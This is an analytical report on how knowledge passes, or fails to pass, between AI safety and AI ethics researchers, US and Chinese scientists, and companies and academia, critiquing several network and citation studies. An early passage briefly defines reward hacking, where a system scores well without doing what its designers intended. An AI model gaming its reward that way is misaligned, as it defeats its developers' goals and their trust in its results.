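# Sharing safety knowledge between separated AI research communities

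## Which communities are separated, and what they would share

Safety knowledge means the concepts, methods and norms for preventing harm from AI systems. Several research communities produce it. Some computer scientists work on keeping very capable systems under human control, while other scholars study discrimination and other harms that deployed systems already cause. Both kinds of work happen in the United States and China, at universities and at the companies that build the largest models. The communities often study related problems, but they publish in different places, get funding from different sources and answer to different governments or employers. One community's results may reach another late, in altered form, or not at all.

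### Safety and ethics

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field of AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the threat that future machines smarter than people could pose to human survival. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into an agenda of five engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics drew instead on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI ethics gained momentum after deployed systems had begun to cause documented harm.

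AI ethics and AI safety researchers are both concerned about the opacity of AI models. Ethics researchers ask whether people subject to an automated decision get an explanation they can act on. Safety researchers trace which components of a model produce a given behaviour, so that they can monitor and control it. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. They found that ethics researchers had not yet widely adopted the tracing techniques that safety researchers built for the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

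Each side has reasons for keeping its distance. Critics of AI safety hold that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes talent and money away from people AI already harms. People on the engineering side complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes in how anyone trains a model. The two sides also differ over what counts as good evidence. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies with human participants less than the others did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. Most of the sample came through a conference that exists to bring the two fields together, so researchers in general may well be further apart.

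Venues and funders reinforce the split. AI ethics has two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, both started in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, and much of its recent work appears as preprints and blog posts. Safety non-profits depend heavily on donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks causes by how much good a given sum can do. The best known, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that money and politics may be the main causes of open hostility between the fields, but they did not measure either.

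### The United States and China

On March 23, 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, published a handbook that linked to a US government sanctions database. The database included dozens of Chinese entities, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, and the link implied that their staff and collaborators could not take part, as The Wire China reported in *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Four days later the China Association for Science and Technology, a Chinese professional body, retaliated. Its *Statement* (2026) ended its travel funding for the conference and stopped it accepting that year's NeurIPS papers as representative achievements in applications for its project funding. The organisers apologised the same day, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). NeurIPS (2026) blamed a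 miscommunication with its lawyers and said the link covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow.

A mistaken link could cause this much alarm because both sides already impose restrictions. Since 2011 a US law known as the Wolf Amendment has barred scientists from using NASA money for bilateral projects with China. In 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule, planned to start in December, that would in effect extend the bar to all federal research money, according to a Washington Post report that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed in *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). In China, people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek reportedly need official approval to travel abroad (Nusca, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). Chinese authorities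 had earlier warned leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, the authorities feared that researchers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire Chinese intellectual property and that executives might be detained as bargaining chips.

### Companies and outside researchers

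Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors. By 2025, Transformer reports, training a leading model took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost moved the work into companies. From about 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish because they were beginning to sell products. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed drafts, mostly for how they would look and seldom for rigour. This is a single anonymous account, but the restrictions themselves are publicly known.

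Secrecy limits what outsiders can check about reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the most widely used safety methods. Developers collect people's preferences among a model's outputs, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would approve of any new output. They then adjust the original model so that its outputs earn higher predicted approval. The procedure assumes, among other things, that a person's preferences stay stable over time and that different people's preferences can sensibly be added together. At a Stanford workshop in 2023, Nathan Lambert of the research institute AI2 pointed out that many such assumptions go unchallenged because most reward models are proprietary (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

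Safety researchers at non-profits are partly responsible for their separation from academia. They often post their results on the web forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, instead of publishing in academic venues. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked such researchers why, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

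### Where the communities overlap

None of these communities is completely isolated. Kasirzadeh, who studies the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, works at both Carnegie Mellon University and the company Google DeepMind. The organising committee of NeurIPS 2026 included members from Peking University, the Chinese company Ant Group and Google DeepMind. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) lists several people who have moved between communities, including Jade Leung, who went from an Oxford research centre to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute.

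Writers also divide these communities in different ways. Bo and colleagues sorted their respondents into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative researchers, since many fit neither "safety" nor "ethics". *A tale of two research communities*, a 2020 blog post from the University of York, described another group, safety engineers with a long record of gathering evidence that systems such as flight-assistance software meet set requirements. These engineers also called their work on machine learning "AI safety", but had little contact with the people who worried about superhuman machines.

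### Concepts, methods and norms

A concept is an idea that lets people pick out and discuss something. "Alignment", for example, usually means that an AI system's behaviour is compatible with human interests, but Valenzuela and Harding found no agreed definition among the workshop's speakers. Roytburg and Miller describe safety researchers as treating alignment as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as asking whose values the system should serve. A sentence in print can be enough to pass on a concept, which also makes it easy for the meaning to change along the way. American and Chinese experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University wrote a glossary with parallel definitions to address this problem.

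A method is a procedure for getting something done, such as training from human feedback. The three steps of that training can be described in a paragraph, but carrying them out takes preference data, computing power and people who know what to do when training goes wrong. Restrictions on people therefore hinder the sharing of methods more than the sharing of concepts. Chinese rules in force since July 1, 2026 limit the dispatch of technical personnel across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The rules do not stop foreigners from reading Chinese papers.

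A norm is a standard for what people ought to do. Developers publish many norms in safety frameworks, which link the dangers of a model to required tests and safeguards. A researcher may understand such a rule but have no power to apply it, because following it can mean delaying a product, which is a decision for management or a regulator. Norms can also be unwritten habits. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an ethnography by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, describes a community that sustains itself through forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes to turn one of this community's informal habits, sharing ideas on forums, into a formal duty to publish research materials. An outsider who read only the community's papers could miss this habit.

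Some evidence suggests that concepts spread between safety and ethics more readily than methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the few papers that engage with the other field or try to combine the two. Depending on the type of engagement, 42 to 50 percent of these papers discussed discrimination and related harms as a risk, compared with 35 percent of all other papers. But only 18 to 25 percent worked on techniques for making systems fairer, compared with 30 percent of the others. The individual differences are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the evidence is only suggestive.

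### How to tell that knowledge has arrived

Suppose that a group on one side of a divide has produced something useful. Evidence that it has reached the other side comes in four grades:

1. The other side cites it.
2. The other side restates it correctly.
3. The other side uses it in its own work.
4. The other side changes its regular practice because of it.

Citations are the easiest link between communities to count, but the weakest evidence of exchange. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI, cites developers' safety frameworks but does not adopt them. It criticises them as products of internal design without democratic deliberation. Most cross-references are more casual. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, 40 percent of safety papers referred to ethics and 25 percent of ethics papers referred to safety, yet more than four in five of those papers showed no substantial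 engagement with the other field. A language model did the scoring. Its scores at first agreed only loosely with the researchers' own, and agreement improved after they read its reasons and revised some of their scores. Small differences in these data therefore deserve little weight, but scoring errors would have to run heavily in one direction to produce a gap this large.

It is easiest to check whether someone has restated an idea correctly when the idea is formal. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under mild assumptions, a system that optimises a measure omitting some of the things a person values will eventually produce arbitrarily bad results for that person. At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell used the same mathematics but interpreted the omitted values as those of people who had been left out, which turned a technical safety result into an argument for including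 them. Some in the audience understood the argument well enough to challenge the right assumption, pointing out that it might fail if the things people value are not independent of one another.

One example of use is an experiment that Deep Ganguli of the AI company Anthropic presented at the same workshop. The company had a method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model ranks outputs according to a written list of principles and the rankings then guide training. Until then, the company's own researchers had written the list. With the Collective Intelligence Project, an outside group, they asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles and propose new ones. A model trained on the public's list performed as well as one trained on the company's list and showed slightly less bias. The experiment counts as use because methods of public participation are common in AI ethics and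 almost absent from AI safety. Showing a change of practice would require evidence that the company went on to write the principles for its products this way because of the experiment.

The fourth grade is hard to establish because it requires showing what caused a change. A company may change course under legal pressure, or reach the same idea independently. In Transformer's report, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, "rediscover" existing methods. People can also borrow another community's vocabulary without changing their work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people can invoke the other community's concerns as cover while leaving their own methods and priorities unchanged, and Bo and colleagues fear "human-washing", the performative use of studies with human participants.

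### What co-authorship and citation record

Most large studies of these divides use either co-authorship networks, which link researchers who have written a paper together, or citation networks, which link papers to the earlier papers they cite. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because it is a more direct sign of collaboration. Citations run in one direction, people make them for many reasons, and they are an imperfect sign that anyone absorbed an idea.

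Co-authorship is an imperfect measure of who learns from whom. Someone can change a whole research programme after reading a rival group's paper closely, without ever writing with that group, and two co-authors may split the work so cleanly that neither learns much from the other. Roytburg and Miller therefore present their main result, that 83 percent of co-author ties stay within safety or within ethics, as a measure of social and institutional separation. Ideas may still pass between the two fields by other routes. They counted only papers at twelve conferences and left out preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears.

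Citations would show some of that quiet reading, but not methods reused without credit or advice shared over lunch or brought by a new employee. The record is probably least complete for work inside companies, where reviewers decide what gets published. The former OpenAI employee said that the prospect of a refusal already affects which projects people take on.

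## How far apart AI safety and AI ethics researchers are

Roytburg and Miller found that 83 percent of co-author ties stay within safety or within ethics, but this figure depends heavily on how they labelled people and which ties they counted. The separation they describe is probably real. There is much weaker evidence for their claim that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals.

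### Sorting papers and people

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning and five cover natural language processing. The others are AIES, FAccT and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". Filtering by these keywords cut the collection to 11,831 papers, many of which belonged to neither field. Among 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the keywords matched 91 percent of safety papers and 80 percent of ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41 and 56 percent.

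Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore read the titles and abstracts and discarded papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, leaving 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

The study used a model to filter the papers and keywords to classify them. A paper containing only safety keywords counted as "pure" safety, one containing only ethics keywords as "pure" ethics, and one containing both as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. The method is rough. For instance, "explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper on explaining loan decisions to rejected applicants could count as pure safety if its abstract contained no ethics keyword.

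Roytburg and Miller then gave each author the combined score of that author's papers. They dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection, because a network full of one-time authors is too sparse to analyse. Of the 4,564 remaining authors, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328, or 51 percent, were mixed.

About half of the people who published repeatedly had used the vocabulary of both fields, which suggests that the two communities are not completely separate. Still, this is less mixing than chance would produce. If every author had exactly two papers, both drawn at random from the collection, about 59 percent of authors would be mixed (1 − 0.446² − 0.459²), and the share would be higher for authors with more papers.

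### How often the two sides write together

Homophily is the share of all counted ties that are between members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller report 73.5 percent for safety authors, 68.2 percent for ethics authors and 83.1 percent overall. The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a tie between a safety author and an ethics author lowers both groups' scores but is counted only once in the overall figure.

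Suppose there are 1,000 ties in the proportions that these percentages imply. Then 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 cross between the fields:

- Safety: 469 ÷ (469 + 169) = 73.5 percent
- Ethics: 362 ÷ (362 + 169) = 68.2 percent
- Overall: (469 + 362) ÷ 1,000 = 83.1 percent

The figures are consistent only if the calculation has no separate category for collaborations with mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". On that reading, the calculation leaves out every collaboration involving the 51 percent of authors who are mixed, and they are the people most likely to connect the fields.

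Another problem with that reading is that it rules out cross ties, which would make homophily 100 percent. A pure safety author has no paper with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has no paper with a safety keyword, so the two cannot have written a paper together. Presumably Roytburg and Miller assigned at least some mixed authors to the side they leaned towards, but they state no rule for doing so.

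If the pure authors formed ties at random, homophily would be about 50 percent (0.55² + 0.45²) rather than 83 percent, since 55 percent of them are in safety and 45 percent in ethics. Using each side's share of ties instead of its share of people gives about 51 percent, and this second estimate holds however Roytburg and Miller sorted the mixed authors. Ties between safety and ethics authors make up 17 percent of the total, about a third of the roughly 49 percent expected from random mixing.

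Roytburg and Miller tested the result against two null models, randomised versions of the network that show what patterns would appear by chance. In one, they kept every tie but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of ties but randomised who was tied to whom. They ran each model a thousand times, and the homophily in the real network was far outside the range either produced (p well below 0.01).

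This rules out a fluke, but the test is easy to pass because the labels come from the same papers that create the ties. When two people write a safety paper together, it moves both their scores towards safety, so co-authors tend to share a label whatever they think of the other field. A single paper with ten authors also creates 45 ties. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in agreement, so I expect almost any pair of research topics would pass the same test.

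Comparing safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics, would be more informative, but Roytburg and Miller do not do this.

Co-authorship also cannot show whether researchers avoid each other or simply work on different things. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro provide some evidence for the second explanation. They had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and found that 78 percent of ethics papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 11 percent of safety papers. They also found that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics. Researchers with such different subjects and evidence would have few occasions to write together even if they got along well. However, part of the contrast results from how Silva and Oduro defined ethics for the models, which was as research on harms to people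 and groups.

The separation is smaller between papers than between people. Roytburg and Miller built a second network in which two papers are linked if they share an author. Its homophily was 71.2 percent. For safety papers alone it was 46.5 percent, meaning that more than half of the counted links involving a safety paper led to an ethics paper. A person who writes one paper with safety researchers and another with ethics researchers links the two papers, even if the two groups never meet. That person can bring a method from one field to the other without creating a tie between a committed safety author and a committed ethics author.

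### Whether a few people hold the network together

Roytburg and Miller looked for brokers, people through whom many of the connections between two groups run. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors leading from safety authors to ethics authors and found that 58.0 percent of these chains passed through the 1 percent of authors with the most co-authors. From this they concluded that exchange between the fields is "critically dependent on a few central individuals".

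The null models give a different impression:

| Share of safety–ethics paths running through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled so that each marks an arbitrary set of people, the top 1 percent still carry 52.9 percent of the paths between the two sets. Only about five percentage points of the concentration are therefore related to the divide between the fields, a statistically significant but small difference. Most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people have very many co-authors.

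That pattern is common in science. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* studied co-authorship in physics, biomedicine and computer science in the late 1990s, and found that on average 64 percent of a scientist's shortest paths to others ran through a single collaborator. Something similar holds inside AI safety. *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post by social science doctoral students, maps the people who wrote 200 safety papers. Fewer than 10 percent had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60 percent of the top quarter for brokerage. The students picked the papers by hand from what practitioners regard as the canon, and commenters objected that 200 was too few, so the shares could change with a larger collection.

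Removing authors from the network does little to support the claim of fragility either. Roytburg and Miller stress that the share of the top 1 percent falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected people. But the top 1 percent of 4,564 people is only about 46, so removing 100 would be expected to eliminate all of them, and the share also falls to zero in both null models. They also write that connectivity decays far faster in the real network than in the null models, but the share of the top 5 percent falls less in the real network (37 points) than with shuffled labels (39 points) or rewired ties (59 points). These percentages describe which people the remaining paths run through. A direct test of fragility would count how many pairs of safety and ethics authors are no longer connected.

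Changes in homophily are somewhat better evidence that well-connected people matter. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raises homophily from 83.1 to 85.8 percent, and removing 400 raises it to 90.7 percent, so these authors seem to supply more than their share of the ties between the two fields. But the larger increase requires removing almost 9 percent of the network, which is much more than a handful of people.

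The abstract attributes more than 85 percent of bridging connections to "just 5% of papers", but the matching result, 88.1 percent, is for the top 5 percent of authors. The abstract still refers to papers in the version that Roytburg and Miller published in conference proceedings in July 2026, although the caption of the results refers to authors. They did drop a sentence from the abstract about how dramatically segregation increases when a few authors or papers disappear.

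Distance is a separate matter from brokerage. A co-author is one hop away, a co-author's co-author two hops away, and so on. Roytburg and Miller report these shares of pairs that can reach each other:

| Within | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hops | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 hops | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 hops | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They emphasise that 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs are within five hops of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers are that close, so part of the apparent barrier between the fields comes from ethics researchers being loosely connected to each other. At seven hops, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field is no longer significant. The divide is clearest at three hops, which probably matters more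 for sharing knowledge, since few people get practical advice through a chain of five or seven acquaintances.

All these distances are also probably overestimates, because the network contains only papers on safety or ethics. Two people who wrote a paper on image recognition together, for example, are directly linked only if they also wrote one on safety or ethics together.

### How papers treat the other field

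Who writes with whom reveals little about whether researchers address the other field's ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined this in the October 2026 version of their study by scoring the papers themselves. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, rated each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly it addresses the other field's positions, and from 1 to 4 on integration, meaning how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Scores below 3 counted as low. The two scales produce four modes:

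| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Radical confrontation means rejecting the other field's framing, for example by arguing that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. In compartmentalized coexistence, a paper places the other field's concerns beside its own without discussing where they conflict. Critical bridging means setting out the disagreements and looking for work the two fields could do together. Of the 3,555 papers in the collection, 19 had no full text. Among the rest, 95.4 percent were disengaged, 72 fell under coexistence, 59 under bridging and 32 under confrontation.

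In ethics, 25 percent of papers refer to the other field, and in safety, 40 percent do. Of these, 5.5 percent of the ethics papers confront the other field, compared with 0.9 percent of the safety papers. Around 5 percent of each group bridge the two fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot detect refusal. A paper that proposes a faster way to trace a model's components, and has no reason to discuss justice, is put in the same category as a paper whose authors dislike ethics research. A paper that mentions the other field only in passing is put there too. Their scoring instructions to the model say that using the other field's concepts or methods is not engagement by itself, and that combining techniques from both fields only as technical ingredients is low integration. An ethics researcher who borrows a safety method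 could therefore count as disengaged. The 95.4 percent figure measures how rarely papers discuss the relationship between the fields, and it overstates how rarely knowledge passes between them.

The scoring is only moderately reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 random papers from the disengaged group. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they revised their scores in light of the model's reasons, so the later figures are not an independent check.

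A sample of 100 is also small for a group of nearly 3,400 papers. If the model misclassified just 1 percent of that group, about 34 papers would be missing from the rare modes, which is a lot compared with the 59 bridging papers. Still, no plausible error rate would make bridging common.

The two fields' writing may be growing more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared titles and abstracts by year and found increasing similarity, mostly because safety papers were becoming more like the average ethics paper. They caution that researchers' use of AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform, may explain some of the recent change.

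### Why value alignment draws both sides

The bridging and confrontational papers share one subject, how to give an AI system the right values. About 31 percent of each group deals with moral reasoning as a way of reducing risk, compared with 10 percent of disengaged papers. Reward modelling, a step in training from human feedback, appears in 25 percent of bridging papers, 38 percent of confrontational papers and 10 percent of disengaged papers.

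Safety researchers have methods for fitting a model to a target, but these methods cannot determine whose values the target should reflect, which is the question ethics researchers ask. Bridging and confrontational papers both treat this question as central. Bridging papers apply safety methods to it, for instance by using reward modelling to represent several groups' values. Confrontational papers object to this step and question whether conflicting values can be combined into a single target at all.

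The opposite is true of robustness, which is whether a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or deliberately misleading. A fifth of disengaged papers address it, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers do. At the disengaged papers' rate, about 12 of the bridging papers would. One likely reason for the gap is that researchers can define and test robustness without taking a position on whose interests matter. For example, they can test whether small changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it.

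The scoring rules probably contribute to the zero as well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the model that showing how a lack of robustness leads to discrimination does not by itself count as integration, yet this is one of the most natural ways for the fields to help each other. They also describe ethics papers on jailbreaking and on whether a system stays fair when the data change. So technical work does overlap, but mostly in papers that don't discuss the divide.

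Even the papers that confront the other field raise many of the same concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second language model identify recurring themes in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. For 14 of the 15 themes, the share of papers raising the theme did not differ significantly between the three modes. About three quarters of the papers from each field argued that claims about safety need better evidence. Of the positions the model recorded on particular risks and remedies, 71 percent were endorsements, 26 percent were conditional endorsements and just over 1 percent were rejections. Nobody checked this coding against independent human judgment, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

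### Whether the two communities should merge

Roytburg and Miller want a single discipline. They regard the two fields' perspectives as complementary and think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Besides shared benchmarks, they propose conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to co-author papers, with reviewers from both sides. This rule would reduce homophily even if the co-authors learned nothing from each other. Their data also cannot establish that the barriers are mainly social, because differences in subject or belief would produce the same pattern of ties.

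Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious. They distinguish between connecting communities, reconciling worldviews and working on shared problems, and argue for the last. Reconciling worldviews may not be feasible, because some of the disagreements are about values, which experiments can't settle. Someone who gives great weight to the survival of future generations and someone who prioritizes people suffering discrimination today can agree on all the facts and still want to spend money differently.

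Full agreement may not be desirable either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think a healthy field should preserve some of these disagreements, and that pressure to agree could produce a false consensus or weaken AI governance. Confrontation can be useful when it rests on careful reading, because it exposes assumptions that colleagues who share them would miss. They concede that they may have undervalued confrontation, and even disengagement, by concentrating on problems that can be bridged. Letting groups work independently may also have benefits, which is another reason for hesitation.

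Their case for shared problems does not require anyone to change sides. One possible shared problem is that safeguards can interfere with each other. Earlier researchers found that methods for reducing toxic language in a model can bias its predictions against marginalised groups. A safety team that tests only for toxic output would miss this bias, while an ethics team that audits only for bias might recommend removing a filter that prevents harm. Other researchers proved that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone.

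## How connected countries, companies and universities are

Researchers in the United States and China have written more AI papers together since 2008 than those in any other two countries. Yet they write together less often than chance would predict given how many papers each country produces, and this shortfall has grown for two decades.

### Two poles in AI research

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) covers nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and 1.2 million other papers that cite them. For each year, it links countries by how many papers their researchers wrote together and, separately, by how often they cited each other.

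Raw counts make the ties between large countries look stronger than they are. In 2021, researchers in France wrote 198 AI papers with colleagues in Italy and 52 with colleagues in Tunisia. But the 52 papers made up almost 15 percent of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 made up about 5 percent of Italy's.

To correct for size, Gallo and colleagues used a null model. They generated 500 random networks per year, in which each country kept, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real total of joint papers or citations. They then scored every link:

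z = (observed count − expected count) ÷ standard deviation of the random counts

A tie counts as significant here if its z-score averaged more than 2 between 2017 and 2021. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries across several continents. China had significant ties with 17, mostly neighbours and countries with which it has strong historical links, such as Pakistan. The United States and China had no significant tie with each other.

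That last result means little by itself, because two countries that both publish many papers can hardly pass the test. When the expected number of joint papers is large, the standard deviation across the random networks is about as large, so a z-score above 2 requires roughly three times the expected number. If a quarter of America's joint papers would be with China by chance, three quarters would have to be with China for the pair to pass. Britain, Germany, Italy and France have no significant ties with one another either.

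The trend is better evidence. Joint papers and mutual citations between the United States and China rose throughout the period from 2000 to 2021, but the expected numbers rose faster, so both z-scores fell. Two other null models, which constrain each country's totals more tightly, gave similar results. Rivalry is probably not the whole explanation, because z-scores also fell between most of the largest producers, including those within Europe. Large countries increasingly worked with smaller partners, which may have reduced the share of their joint papers written with one another.

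The "two poles" are the United States and China as centres towards which other countries have moved, sometimes towards both at once. Gallo and colleagues sorted the 30 most productive countries by how their ties changed:

| Change from 2000 to 2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the US, away from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Towards both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
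| Towards China, away from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Towards China, no clear trend with the US | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

These placements show which way each country moved, not which country it is aligned with. India moved sharply away from the United States but still had a significant tie with it at the end of the period. Some placements also depend on the choice of null model. Under one alternative, Australia moved towards both countries and Russia moved away from the United States.

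Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Science and Public Policy*) used 1.4 million publications to cover more recent years. They divided the history into a Western-led network (2000–2009), China's rise as a second centre (2010–2016), peak collaboration amid political strain (2017–2021) and "strategic bifurcation" (2022–2025). They found that China leads in volume, while the United States keeps more structural influence in the network, which fits its larger number of significant partners in the other study.

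One study found that joint work peaked from 2017 to 2021, while the other found that those years were part of a long decline. Both can be right, because joint work can reach a record while falling further below what chance would predict. Only Zhang and colleagues have evidence for the years since 2022, because the AI papers in the other study stop in 2021.

### Whether politics caused the change

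Zhang and colleagues attribute the recent pattern increasingly to political intervention. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) makes a similar argument about machine learning, where the international share of papers fell between 2020 and 2024. It links the fall to reduced work between China and the United States and cites figures from Stanford's AI Index, in which the number of joint AI papers by the two countries roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021 but grew only 2.1 percent in 2021. Few researchers could travel that year because of the pandemic, so the slow growth is weak evidence about the effect of policy.

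Between 2018 and 2022, the share of China's papers with a foreign co-author fell in all 20 subject categories examined in *The Securitization of Science* (2026). It fell by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 points in psychology. This gives a reason to doubt that policy was the main cause, because restrictions on sensitive technology should have reduced the share more in engineering than in psychology. The paper points instead to growth in research capacity within China, since writing many more papers at home lowers a country's international share even if it keeps all its foreign partners.

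However, this explanation does not account for the gap that Gallo and colleagues found. They calculated the expected number of joint papers from each country's international collaborations, so a boom in domestic papers would not raise that number. Policy may explain part of the gap, but these studies cannot show how much.

### Steady joint work at one conference

In January 2026, WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* reported that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 a year earlier.

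The number of joint papers rose by 5 percent while the total rose by 18 percent, so the joint share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. A change that small could easily be due to chance. WIRED's phrase "fairly constant" fits these two years, but they are too short a period to reveal a trend that developed over two decades.

A steady count of joint papers also doesn't show how many to expect given each country's output. Chinese institutions were among the largest sources of papers at the 2025 conference, and KrASIA reported that Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation of accepted authors, followed by Google. If, hypothetically, American and Chinese institutions each appeared on a third of the papers, random pairing would put both on about one paper in nine, or nearly 590 papers. Collaboration isn't random, since most people write with colleagues nearby, but the example shows how 141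 joint papers can be a large number and still be well below what the two countries' output would predict. WIRED did not report how many papers each country had, so the actual expected number can't be calculated from its figures.

The count is rough. The journalist Will Knight had Codex, OpenAI's coding model, write a script that searched the author fields for American and Chinese institutions. He then checked as many results as he could by hand. The same analysis found the transformer architecture in only 292 papers with Chinese authors. That looks too low for a conference of this size, so the search for models and methods probably found only prominent uses.

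Using another country's work is better evidence than citing it that knowledge has arrived, so even an incomplete count of such use is informative. Llama models, released by the American company Meta, were a key element in 106 papers with Chinese authors, and Qwen, from China's Alibaba, appeared in 63 papers with American authors. Researchers can use these models without a co-author from the other country, so this borrowing could continue even if co-authorship collapsed.

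Much of the existing joint work probably comes from researchers who have moved between the United States and China. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) examined about 363,000 AI scientists and matched those who had moved with others of similar career length, output and citations. After moving from the United States to China, scientists had an American-based co-author on 54 percent of their papers, compared with 3 percent for matched scientists in China who had not moved. In the other direction, the figures were 42 and 1.5 percent.

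People who move may already have had more contacts abroad, so the move itself may not have caused the whole difference. The difference is still very large, and it makes joint work vulnerable to limits on travel and hiring. Such limits would probably take some years to affect co-authorship, because existing partners can keep working together from a distance.

### Safety research by country

All these figures describe AI research in general. Safety research is such a small part of it that the two countries could stop working together on safety without visibly changing the totals.

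The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* that researchers released about 30,000 articles related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022, around 2 percent of all AI research. ETO defined safety to include algorithmic fairness and gender bias, so its collection covers both communities compared in the previous section.

| Authors from | All safety articles | Most-cited 10 percent |
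|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 58% |
| Europe | 19% | 15% |
| China | 12% | 20% |

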